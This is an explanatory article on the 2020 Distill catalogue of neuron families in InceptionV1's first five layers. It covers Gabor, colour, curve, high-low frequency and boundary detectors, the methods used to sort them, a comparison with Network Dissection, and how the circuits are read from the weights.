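# An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1: the 2020 catalogue of neuron families by Olah and colleagues

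## What the catalogue covers and how its neurons were sorted

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* is a catalogue of the 1,056 artificial neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, a neural network that assigns photographs to categories. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter published it in 2020 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. Training, not human design, shaped what the neurons detect. Olah's team judged what each neuron responds to and sorted the neurons into families, such as curve detectors or detectors of one colour beside another. The catalogue was meant mainly to help researchers find their way around the network.

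The catalogue is the second article in Distill's Circuits thread, a series of short pieces on the inner workings of neural networks. The first, *Zoom In*, appeared in March 2020. In it, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits arise in different networks. Later articles picked single neuron families from the catalogue for close study. Distill's editors asked readers to treat everything in the thread as early, exploratory research.

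### The network and its first five layers

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced the InceptionV1 architecture in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) and called their competition entry GoogLeNet. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, it won the classification task in that year's contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The task has 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, so the catalogue covers roughly the tenth of them closest to the input.

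The network takes in a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one grid of numbers into another. Each neuron in the first layer, conv2d0, has 147 weights, one for each colour at each position in a square 7 pixels wide and 7 high. Training sets these weights. The network lays the square over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds the products and a constant. It then moves the square two pixels along and repeats the calculation. This produces a channel, which is a map of 112 by 112 values, one for each position of the square. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a channel is one detector applied across the whole image, and the catalogue counts it as one neuron.

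Each sum then passes through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

activation = max(0, constant + sum of weight × input)

A positive weight pushes the neuron towards firing and a negative weight pushes it away. If the total is below zero, the neuron outputs zero, so it can be inactive most of the time. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the thread, reports that curve detectors fire at only about 10% of positions.

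Later layers do the same arithmetic on the channels of the layer before. A neuron in conv2d1 has 64 weights, one for each neuron of conv2d0, because this layer is a 1x1 convolution, which mixes the channels at a single position. A neuron in conv2d2 has 576 weights because it takes in a 3x3 patch of all 64 channels. The network also shrinks the grid between some layers by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

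The last two layers, mixed3a and mixed3b, each split into four branches that process the same input in parallel. The first branch is a 1x1 convolution. The second and third apply a 1x1 convolution followed by a 3x3 and a 5x5 convolution, respectively. The fourth pools the input and then applies a 1x1 convolution. In the second and third branches, the 1x1 convolution saves computation by reducing the number of channels, which in mixed3a drops from 192 to 96 before the 3x3 convolution and to 16 before the 5x5. The network stacks the outputs of the four branches, for a total of 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 neurons in mixed3a and 128 + 192 + 96 + 64 = 480 in mixed3b.

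| Layer | Operation | Grid of positions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7x7 convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 1x1 convolution | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3x3 convolution | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | four branches | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | four branches | 28 × 28 | 480 |

These counts follow from Szegedy and colleagues' table of layers and add up to 1,056. The total excludes the 272 channels in the opening 1x1 steps of mixed3a and mixed3b, which have no entries in the catalogue. Olah's team generally treated such a step and the larger convolution after it as a single operation, even though there is a ReLU between them. They did include conv2d1 as a layer, although Szegedy and colleagues list it as the same kind of preparatory step.

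### From a neuron to a family

The catalogue grew out of Olah's wish to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1. To judge what a neuron responds to, the team usually began with a feature visualisation, an image generated to activate that neuron strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier Distill article, explains the method. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Without further constraints, this tends to produce fine, unnatural patterns that happen to excite the neuron. Practitioners therefore penalise fine detail, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps so that only patterns robust to these changes survive.

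Dataset examples come next. These are real photographs that activate the neuron. They show what activates it in practice, but they cannot separate the cause from whatever tends to accompany it. Optimised images can help with this. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a neuron in a later layer, mixed4a, that fires for pictures of baseballs, but whose optimised image suggests it may be responding to stripes. An optimised image normally shows a single extreme case, however, so it can also mislead. For another mixed4a neuron, it suggested the top of a dog's head. A more varied set of optimised images pointed to fur texture in general, and the photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

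The team then examined the weights. Incoming weights show which neurons in the previous layer excite or inhibit a given neuron, and outgoing weights show which neurons in the next layer use its output. The online version displays every neuron's 50 strongest connections in each direction, so readers can check for cherry-picking. In conv2d0 the weights connect directly to pixels, so anyone can view them as a small picture. In later layers, readers can interpret a weight only if they already know what the neuron at its other end responds to. In his 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah made this dependence central to the method, which is to understand the neurons first and then the weights between them. An early misreading can therefore cause others in later layers. The wiring is also not fully independent evidence for the families, because the team had already consulted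 it when defining them.

In the last step, people judged which neurons in a layer detect variations of one thing, such as the same edge at a dozen angles, and grouped them. The article includes no measure of how often two people sorting the neurons separately would have agreed.

The catalogue refers to each neuron by its feature visualisation rather than by a number. Olah's team aptly compared this to using variable names in a computer program. A name like "total_price" makes code readable but doesn't prove what the variable contains. Similarly, a picture of a curve is far easier to remember than "mixed3b, 379", but it shows only one strong stimulus for that neuron, not how the neuron responds to weaker curves or to something else altogether. A single picture can be badly misleading for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that seem unrelated.

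The team called the families "ad-hoc, human defined collections of features". They suspected that some are "real", but described many others as categories of convenience or ones in which they had little confidence. A few neurons have whole articles about them, while the team spent only a few minutes on many others. In mixed3b, the team left a good number of neurons outside any neat category, including some that seem partway to detecting an animal body part but still respond to much else.

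In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had listed seven kinds of evidence that a neuron really detects curves. A few minutes' look can draw on the four just described, which are the optimised image, the photographs, and the weights in and out. The other three take custom work. Researchers draw artificial curves and measure the response, rotate photographs to see whether the next neuron in the family starts responding as the first stops, and rebuild the detector by setting its weights by hand. Olah and colleagues conceded that even all seven do not rule out some rare second stimulus, and a brief look leaves much more room for that possibility. In his talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of about 80% in early vision. If early vision there means the same five layers, some 200 of the 1,056 neurons lacked a good explanation. He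 gave no criterion for "quite well", so the figure is best read as an informed impression.

### What sorting without a theory can show

Olah's team defended sorting neurons into families by citing Dmitri Mendeleev, who is said to have found the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them. They acknowledged that some historians doubt he used cards. They also noted that biologists classified species long before evolution and genetics explained why the classes exist.

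The catalogue is only partly comparable to Mendeleev's periodic table. Mendeleev ordered the elements by quantities that any chemist could measure, mainly atomic weight, and left gaps for undiscovered elements. Chemists later discovered gallium, scandium and germanium, with properties close to his forecasts. People came to trust his table because its predictions could have been wrong. The catalogue groups neurons by resemblance as judged by a handful of people, which is a looser principle, and it contains no list of predicted neurons.

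A family can still help predict undiscovered members. For example, high-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that each prefers a limited range of angles and that together they span the full circle. A gap at some angle in such a family would therefore suggest a missing member. Gorton (2024) later found curve detectors that were absent from the neuron families. They were features recovered with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites a layer's activity in terms of a larger set of features, and could not be found by examining one neuron at a time. This result supports grouping by family, but it is evidence against using single neurons as the units to sort.

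Even without a theory, going through every neuron in turn can also reveal kinds that nobody thought to look for. Olah and colleagues had not anticipated the high-low frequency detectors and were at first confused by them. They also saw these detectors and the curve detectors in several other networks, which would be odd if the families were arbitrary. But they called this evidence anecdotal, and the same people examined those networks with the same expectations. They left open whether the families are clusters in the network or a convenience for the people studying it.

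### The comparison with Network Dissection

An automatic way of labelling neurons already existed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of a long list of concepts appears: 584 objects, 234 parts, 468 scenes, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Their program runs all the images through a network and keeps, for each neuron, the strongest 0.5% of its activations. It enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image and compares the highlighted region with the region marked for each concept. The score is the area that the two share, divided by the area that they cover together, with both areas totalled over the relevant images:

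score = shared area ÷ combined area

A neuron counts as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels.

Olah's team looked at such labels for mixed3b and did not believe many of them. Neurons that looked like curve, boundary or eye detectors in the photographs had weak matches to whole objects, which such an early layer is unlikely to detect. In their best example, neuron 372, the top label was "cat", but the neuron appears to detect whiskers that point to the left. Whiskers lie inside the region marked as cat, so the overlap is real, but the label describes the neuron poorly. The method could not have produced the right label, because Bau and colleagues merged labels that differed only in words such as "left" and "top". This removed direction from the labels, and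 direction is what distinguishes the members of many early families.

Bau and colleagues' own test with human raters shows the same weakness in early layers. They used neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, that already had human-written descriptions raters accepted. In the first layer, raters found 37% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 82% of the human ones. By the fifth layer, the figures were 71% and 91%. Bau and colleagues attributed the low early figure to their set of concepts, which had too few colours and textures to match what such neurons respond to. In results their laboratory, MIT CSAIL, has posted for the third layer of one network, 110 of 384 neurons receive a label, and seven of those labels are "grass", with scores from 0.04 to 0.12.

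The program's advantage is that anyone can repeat its procedure on any network and get the same result, with numbers to compare. Bau and colleagues used it to test an assumption behind hand-sorting, that single neurons are sensible things to label. They replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of them, which preserve all the information, and the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%. This supports the choice to catalogue neurons one by one, although the test concerned a late layer of a different network.

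Human sorters are not limited to a fixed list of concepts, but they may favour what they can name or stop at the first plausible reading. The whisker interpretation of neuron 372 is a judgement of this sort, and the catalogue mentions no test with artificial whiskers. Later work has narrowed the gap between the two approaches. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) criticises earlier automatic methods for their fixed label sets and introduces MILAN, a model that writes free-text descriptions of the image regions that activate a neuron most. The paper's example for a neuron in AlexNet's second layer is horizontal lines on the lower boundary of objects, which includes both a direction and a position. Because MILAN starts from the strongest activations, it can still miss a second, weaker kind of response.

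## The neuron families seen in each layer

Two families cover most of the first layer. The fifth layer has more than a dozen, and many of its neurons belong to none of them. From the first layer to the fifth, the patterns that excite the neurons change gradually from short edges and pairs of colours to lines, curves and textures, and then to object boundaries, fur and small heads. Some of the simplest families are still present in the fifth layer.

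### conv2d0: Gabor filters and colour contrast

A Gabor filter responds to an edge, or to parallel light and dark stripes, at one angle. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, cite the catalogue for a count of 28 Gabor filters in conv2d0, which is 44% of its 64 neurons. They also built an artificial set of 28 from the standard formula. In their version, the weight at a point (x, y) is

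weight = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πx′ / λ + ψ), where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential makes them fade away from the centre. The angle of the stripes is θ, the width of one light-dark cycle is λ, and σ controls how far the pattern extends. Changing the phase, ψ, shifts the stripes sideways, and a shift of half a cycle swaps light and dark. A Gabor filter's response therefore depends on exactly where the edge falls in its patch and which side is dark. Overall brightness matters much less, because in an evenly lit patch the positive and negative weights roughly cancel. Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, so one can respond to an edge the other misses.

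Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side of the patch and a roughly opposite hue on the other, such as green beside purple or orange beside blue. According to *Distill*, an account of the catalogue in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the two families together make up 85% of the layer. That implies there are 26 or 27 colour contrast detectors and nine or ten neurons outside both families.

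Olah's team called the filters in the first layer "messy". Other image classifiers they had examined have cleaner edges and colour pairs in their first layer, and so does a later version of InceptionV1 written with the software library TF-Slim. The team's explanation is that useful gradients may barely reach the first layer during training. A gradient measures how a change in one weight would alter the network's error. Training calculates gradients backwards from the network's answer, and the first layer is furthest from it. InceptionV1 predates the widespread use of two techniques that ease this problem: batch normalisation, which keeps the values in each layer within a steady range, and Adam, which adapts the size of the training step for each weight.

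The TF-Slim version does use batch normalisation, and in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) think this is the likely reason for its cleaner weights. This is a guess, and Olah and colleagues concede in the catalogue that they had no way of knowing. Comparing two finished networks cannot separate the effect of batch normalisation from other differences in training. A proper test would train the same network with and without batch normalisation, keeping everything else the same.

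### conv2d1: the same patterns with more tolerance

The 64 neurons of conv2d1 respond to much the same patterns as those of conv2d0, but many tolerate more variation in them. A complex Gabor fires for an edge at its preferred angle, largely regardless of the edge's exact position and which side is dark. For example, a vertical one can fire on both sides of a dark tree trunk against a bright sky, while a simple Gabor filter would respond to only one side. Neuroscientists had long known of similarly tolerant cells in the visual cortex, which they call complex cells.

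Dey and colleagues list the catalogue's other families in this layer as low frequency, Gabor, colour contrast, multicolour, colour and hatch, plus an uncategorised group. Low-frequency units respond to broad, gradual changes from light to dark instead of fine stripes. Some of the Gabor-like units respond to a wider range of angles than those in conv2d0, and the colour contrast units also tolerate more variation. Hatch units respond to a texture of crossed lines. Olah and colleagues point out that this texture looks the same after a quarter turn, so a set of rotated hatch detectors repeats every 90 degrees.

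A neuron said to "ignore" a variation tolerates it only to a degree. *Curve Detectors* reports that tiny changes in the angle of a drawn curve can sharply alter a neuron's response, and that similar fragility appears as early as the Gabor family in conv2d1.

Dey's team also checked whether the properties that distinguish members of these families appear in the network's overall activity. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. They then applied independent component analysis, a statistical method that separates measurements into independent sources of variation, and generated images along each of 16 components. Based on the catalogue, they expected seven kinds of variation: the frequency, angle and phase of Gabor filters, and four colour pairs (green and purple, orange and blue, green and red, blue and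 red). They found all seven in both conv2d0 and conv2d1. When they used principal component analysis, a more common method, they did not find Gabor frequency in conv2d0 or the green-red pair in either layer.

This provides only modest support for the catalogue's descriptions. People had to interpret the generated images, and they already knew what they hoped to find. Dey and colleagues warn of confirmation bias and note that no numerical measure of success exists for these layers. Their test also does not establish which neurons belong in which family.

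### conv2d2: lines, small curves and textures

The first true line detectors appear in conv2d2. They respond more to one long line than to a Gabor filter's repeating stripes, and they make up about 48 of the layer's 192 neurons (25%). Other units respond to corners, to lines that spread apart, and to tiny curves. A single neuron detects a very small circle. All these shape detectors also fire moderately for incomplete versions of their pattern. For instance, a line detector responds somewhat to a small curve that touches the line's path.

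*Curve Detectors* divides the curve units here into two types. Concentric curve units respond best to several nested curves of increasing radius, all facing the same way. Combed edge units respond to curves and to lines with shorter lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Curve units in conv2d2 also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, a response the article calls an echo.

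Much of the rest of the layer responds to texture or colour. Some texture units respond to fine detail anywhere in their patch, others to coarse patterns, hatching or Gabor-like stripes. A few respond to one texture on one side and a different texture on the other. This is also the first layer with colour centre-surround units, which respond to one colour in the middle and another around it.

### mixed3a: frequency changes, curves and small circles

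Neurons become much more varied in mixed3a. Fifteen of its 256 neurons, or 6%, are high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture next to smooth areas. Many of the photographs that activate them show a sharp object against an out-of-focus background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also shows strong responses where there is no object boundary, as with the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark.

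These detectors seem to ignore what the fine texture depicts. When the researchers generated varied images for one of them, the contrast between fine and coarse texture remained in every image while other details changed. Colour may have a small influence. The generated images show only greens and magentas on the finely textured side, possibly because some neurons that feed the detectors respond slightly to those colours.

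Curve detectors in mixed3a no longer need concentric curves, though they still have echoes. Other units respond to small circles and eyes, and brightness gradient units respond to a gradual change from light to dark. The layer also has triangle detectors, but that name may overstate their role. Triangles may excite these neurons most, but Olah's team found that later neurons often seem to use them simply as detectors of several edges at once, or as one of many inputs for detecting outlines that bulge outwards.

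### mixed3b: boundaries, curved shapes, fur and heads

Some of the 480 neurons in mixed3b hardly seem to belong in early vision, most clearly the boundary detectors. They can look like edge or curve detectors in generated images and photographs, but they respond to several signs that one object ends and another begins, including edges, changes in colour and changes in the fineness of texture. Their response mostly doesn't depend on the direction of the change. For example, a vertical boundary detector responds about equally whether the fine texture is on the left or the right.

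The ten curve detectors in this layer, 2% of its neurons, are the ones the thread examined most closely. *Zoom In* gives the typical radius of their curves as around 60 pixels, but *Curve Detectors* found that they accept a wide range of radii and respond partially to straight edges at the right angle. They have no echoes. Brightness, texture and colour have little effect on them, although they fire slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour or when short lines cross the curve at right angles. Some drawn curves raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs.

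The results on ordinary photographs were more mixed. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated neuron 379. Most of the strong activations came from images that he judged to contain a curve in roughly the neuron's preferred direction. Weak activations were far more common, and many came from images in which he saw no curve. *Curve Detectors* weights each activation by its size and frequency, and attributes 55% of the neuron's total output to clear or imperfect curves. Part of the rest came from faint curves that he missed, which the researchers found by tracing what had excited the neuron. The label "curve detector" is therefore very reliable for strong activations but less accurate for weak ones.

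The ten curve detectors in mixed3b belong to a larger group. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) count 30 curve-related neurons in the layer, or 6% of it. These include detectors of circles, spirals, S-shapes and double curves (two curves facing in different directions). Other shape units detect divots, which are sharp curves that stick out, and curves facing away from the middle, which Olah's team calls "evolutes". The team used the name "curve detector" only for neurons that respond to a simple curve, not for those that respond to a larger shape with curves in it.

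Oriented fur detectors respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, like hair on a person's head. They may be found only in networks trained on ImageNet, which has many categories of dog. The layer also contains eye detectors and crude detectors of very small heads. Other units resemble those found two layers earlier, including colour centre-surround, texture and brightness gradient detectors.

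### Colour across the five layers

Colour runs through all five layers, and new families add to the older ones without replacing them. The colour contrast detectors of conv2d0 and conv2d1 vary in both hue and angle, and Olah and colleagues describe how the two interact. Take a detector that responds to green on the left and purple on the right. Moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel puts purple on the left and green on the right. Turning the original detector by half a circle does exactly the same, so

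(hue + 180°, angle) = (hue, angle + 180°)

A complete family therefore has to cover all 360 degrees of angle but only 180 degrees of hue.

Centre-surround units first appear in conv2d2. They detect a spot of one colour surrounded by the opposite colour, such as green surrounded by purple. This pattern looks the same at any angle, so the units have no preferred orientation. They still depend on hue, and different units in the family detect different pairs of opposite colours. Colour contrast detectors remain in this layer and the next two.

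From mixed3a on, many units compare colour with the absence of colour, whereas earlier units mostly compare a colour with its near opposite, such as blue with yellow. A black-and-white detector fires when its patch contains no colour, and almost all of its large incoming weights are negative. It may help the network recognise greyscale photographs, which could be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. Related units respond to grey on one side and colour on the other, almost regardless of which colour it is. Some later units respond to grey in the centre and colour around it, or the reverse. Centre-surround units that compare two opposite hues, as in earlier layers, also continue into mixed3b and as far as the seventh or eighth layer of the network.

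Voss and colleagues count nine black-and-white versus colour detectors in mixed3a, or about 4% of the layer. All nine are in the branch with the 5x5 convolution, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If training had distributed them at random, the chance of all nine being there would be less than one in 100 million. The 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are also all in that layer's 5x5 branch, which has 96 of its 480 neurons.

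This is good evidence that the two families reflect real structure in the network, since people grouped the neurons by what excites them, while training determined which branch they ended up in. A 5x5 convolution covers a wider area than the others, which might suit both kinds of detector. Voss and colleagues accept that width could play a part, but point out that it does not explain why the 5x5 branch has no curve detectors in mixed3a and no colour detectors in mixed3b.

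### Neurons that fit no family

Every layer has some neurons that are hard to categorise, and a few of them may be polysemantic. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which Olah's team could not categorise, appears to be polysemantic, according to Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024).

Olah's team found the neurons in mixed3b the most frustrating to describe, and they attribute this to the layer straddling two levels of abstraction. Many of its neurons respond to something too complicated to call an edge, a curve or a texture, but not specific enough to call an object or a body part.

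How simple a neuron seems can depend heavily on the vocabulary used to describe it. Neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, looks like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responds, puzzlingly, at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it can be described more simply as a detector of the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. *Curve Detectors* uses this neuron to illustrate how subjective such judgements can be. Some of the unsorted neurons in mixed3b may also have a simple description that nobody has thought of yet, and others may have none.

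## How later families are built from earlier ones, read from the weights

The catalogue sorts neurons by what excites them and explains how some of these responses arise. Olah's team traced the strongest connections of selected neurons in each layer back to the previous layer. These connections often have a simple geometric meaning. For example, curve detectors arranged around a centre form a circle detector.

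### Reading a circuit

A neuron in a 5x5 convolution has a separate grid of 25 weights for each channel it takes in. The team ranked these grids by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

norm = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₂₅²)

Squaring removes the sign, so a strongly inhibiting input ranks as high as a strongly exciting one. The team then drew each high-ranking grid of weights as a small picture next to the feature visualisation of the earlier neuron. A positive weight at the top left means the later neuron fires more when the earlier one fires at the top left of its window.

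*Zoom In* gives an example, the grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one facing the same way. The positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or near zero. The later neuron therefore fires when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Early detectors that face the opposite way connect to it through negative weights along the same path. This inhibition may be why the curve detectors in mixed3b lack the echoes of earlier curve units.

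These grids are partly an approximation, because of the narrow 1x1 step before the 5x5 convolution. The channels in this bottleneck are often polysemantic, so Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, prefer to skip over them. They multiply the two sets of weights to get an "expanded weight" from an earlier neuron A to a later neuron B at position p:

expanded weight = sum over k of (weight from A to k) × (weight from k to B at p)

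Here k runs over the channels in between. The formula leaves out the ReLU after the 1x1 convolution. This makes no difference when every channel is positive, but when a channel's sum is negative, the network passes on zero while the expanded weight still counts the negative amount. For neurons in the pooling branch, the team repeated a single weight across the pooling area, although max pooling passes on only the largest value in it.

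### How complex Gabors ignore which side is dark

The complex Gabors of conv2d1 depend on the pairs of Gabor filters with opposite weights in conv2d0. Let x be the weighted sum that one filter computes at some position. Its partner computes −x, if both constants are zero. After the ReLU, at most one of the two is active. A later neuron that gives both a weight of 1 receives

max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

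For example, if a filter has only two weights, −1 and +1, and its two pixels have brightness 2 and 5, the weighted sum x is 3. The filter outputs 3, and its partner, which has the opposite weights, outputs 0. Swapping the pixels makes x = −3, and the outputs become 0 and 3. The total is 3 both times, so it doesn't depend on which side is dark. Without the ReLU, the outputs would be x and −x, and the total would always be 0.

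This sum still depends on exact position. Sliding a striped pattern sideways by a quarter of a cycle takes x from its peak to zero. A second pair of filters, offset by a quarter of a cycle, can respond where the first pair does not. If each pair peaks at 1 and the pattern has shifted by an angle φ within its cycle, the total is |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which varies only between 1 and about 1.41. Max pooling between conv2d0 and conv2d1 further reduces the dependence on position, but it means the real sum is only roughly |x|. Complex Gabors also have positive weights from filters at several similar angles, so a slightly tilted edge excites them too.

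Evidence from another network supports the idea that ReLU causes the pairs. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, searched AlexNet for each filter's nearest opposite, using cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated weights. The similarities in the first layer were far more negative than those among random filters, and they moved towards zero in deeper layers. Shang's team reasoned that ReLU discards negative sums, so a network that needs both signs has to learn each filter twice. They then built networks that automatically pass on both max(0, x) and max(0, −x) for each filter, and the pairs disappeared. On the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, such a network had an average error of 9.4%, compared with 10.2% for the standard version, which had twice as many weights.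 Units that passed on only |x| were not good enough for large-scale image recognition, which suggests that later layers also need information about which side is dark.

Olah's team calls the complex Gabor an early example of "union over cases", in which a network detects several cases separately and then combines them. Much later in InceptionV1, neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed a neuron that responds to both.

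### Shapes and colours from simpler parts

Line detectors in conv2d2 combine edge units, but colour also contributes. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* shows that a colour change across the line excites them, whatever the hues, while a colour change along the line inhibits them.

The tiny circle detector in the same layer and a detector of diverging lines use similar parts in different arrangements. Edges that point outwards from the centre of the window excite the diverging-line detector, and edges at right angles to that direction excite the circle detector. In mixed3a, small circle detectors combine tiny curves from conv2d2, each in its matching position around the centre, with input from the earlier circle detector. Turning the curves to face away from the centre produces an evolute detector. The same arrangements recur at larger scales in mixed3b and mixed4a.

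*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used a different method to study a circle detector in a convolutional network: removing weights while preserving the neuron's response to chosen images, then comparing the weights that remained. The neuron relied on separate sets of weights for arcs at different rotations, as one would expect if it assembles a circle from differently angled curves. Arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared weights.

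Triangle detectors in mixed3a combine line detectors in a similar way. The oriented fur detectors in mixed3b combine simpler fur units from mixed3a, arranged so that the hair directions converge.

Colour centre-surround detectors are built from colour contrast units. At the right edge of a green spot on a purple background, green is on the left and purple on the right, and at the left edge the order is reversed. A detector for this spot has positive weights from the matching contrast unit at each place around the edge.

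The black-and-white detector works mostly by inhibition. Ignoring position, its response is roughly

activation = max(0, b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …)

where b is a positive constant, each c is the activation of a colour unit, and each w is the size of a negative weight. As an illustration, let b be 1 and every w be 2. If no colour unit fires, the output is 1. If a single colour unit fires with an activation of 1, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. In logical terms, the neuron computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). The match is only rough, because a faint colour with an activation of 0.25 would reduce the output to 0.5 without silencing it.

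### The high-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* traces how the network builds and uses the 15 detectors in mixed3a. The researchers first measured how these neurons responded to artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They varied the angle of the image, and also the ratio between the two frequencies to check that each neuron's preferred angle did not depend on one particular pair of patterns.

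The weights suggest that high-low frequency detectors create their preference for an angle by placing directionless texture units on opposite sides, rather than inheriting it from conv2d2 units that already respond to a texture change in one direction. Most of the inputs to neuron 110 fall into two groups, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. One group excites the neuron on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The other high-low frequency detectors have the same two groups of inputs, with the spatial pattern turned to a different angle.

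To check that the groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few simpler components. For detector n, conv2d2 neuron c and position p, they approximated the weights as

weight(n, c, p) ≈ H(c) × S(n, p) + L(c) × T(n, p)

H and L each assign one number, zero or higher, to every conv2d2 neuron. S and T are spatial maps that can be positive or negative. The procedure uses no information about frequency, yet the feature visualisation for H showed generic fine texture and the one for L showed coarse texture. The researchers then tested H and L on single-frequency images rotated to many angles. H responded to high frequencies and L to low ones, largely regardless of angle.

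The maps S and T are nearly exact opposites. On one side, fine texture excites a detector and coarse texture inhibits it by about the same amount, and on the other side the signs reverse. Each column of weights resembles the 1-2-1 pattern of the Sobel filter, a standard hand-designed edge detector. In effect, a high-low frequency detector is an edge detector that compares the fineness of texture instead of brightness.

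Not every connection fits this scheme. The weights from neuron 181 in conv2d2 to neuron 70 in mixed3a match those from the general fine-texture group, although neuron 181 already responds to a difference in texture between two sides and might be expected to contribute along the dividing line. InceptionV1's bottleneck could also make the split into two components look cleaner than it otherwise would, since it forces the weights through a few channels. But the researchers found similar components in networks without this bottleneck.

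They also found individual neurons of this kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Each network's family covers the full circle of angles. The neurons lie 29%, 33% and 29% of the way through these networks, counted in layers, compared with 33% in InceptionV1. This suggests that the family is not peculiar to one network. The close match in depth is weaker evidence than it looks, because AlexNet has so few layers that a shift of one layer would change its figure by more than 10 percentage points. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places has at least three candidate detectors, so the family does not seem to depend on ImageNet's categories.

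### Combining the signs of a boundary

In mixed3b, high-low frequency detectors mainly help detect boundaries. The researchers ranked the layer's neurons by the size of their weights from the whole family, and eight of the top 20 were boundary detectors of some sort. Others detect bumps, divots, lines, curves or textures.

Edges, colour contrasts, ends of lines and high-low frequency detectors all excite neuron 345, a vertical boundary detector. Its weights from high-low frequency detectors facing left and right are positive along a vertical strip. The two kinds work like a Gabor filter and its negative, so neuron 345 responds whichever side has the fine texture. High-low frequency detectors also inhibit some mixed3b neurons at positions where an object should continue unbroken, so a boundary there reduces those neurons' activation.

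This circuit also shows a weakness of expanded weights. *Visualizing Weights* traces neuron 345 two layers back to neuron 89 in conv2d2, which responds to fine texture. At a given position, neuron 89 excites one high-low frequency detector and inhibits the one facing the other way. Multiplying the weights through both layers gives a positive and a negative contribution that cancel, so fine texture appears to have no influence on the boundary detector. In the real network, the ReLU prevents this cancellation by setting the inhibited detector's output to zero instead of letting it go negative.

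### Why rotated neurons have rotated weights

Members of a family usually have matching circuits as well as matching responses. Suppose neuron b detects a curve and neuron T(b) detects the same curve turned by 90 degrees. Turning the image moves every piece of the curve to a new position, where a different member of the earlier family responds to it. If T(b) gives these new responses the same weights that b gave to the original ones, the two totals will be equal. Olah and colleagues write this as

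weight from a to b = weight from T(a) to T(b)

where T turns both the preferred angle and the position. Fine-texture units have no preferred angle, so between high-low frequency detectors only the spatial grid of weights turns. The circuit from colour contrast to centre-surround units has the same pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged. Between early and later curve detectors, the grid turns and each input also shifts to the family member at the corresponding angle.

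A similar rule holds for hue. In the examples that Olah and colleagues selected for clarity, a centre-surround unit is excited by the earlier unit with the same hue and inhibited by units with slightly different hues. Because of this symmetry, an explanation of one neuron largely covers its whole family.

The match is only approximate. Some families have gaps, and one member may have a connection that the others lack. A square grid of weights can be rotated exactly only in 90-degree steps, so ten curve detectors spread around the circle can't all be perfect rotations of one another. Olah and colleagues illustrated the rule with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, chosen partly for their clean weights.

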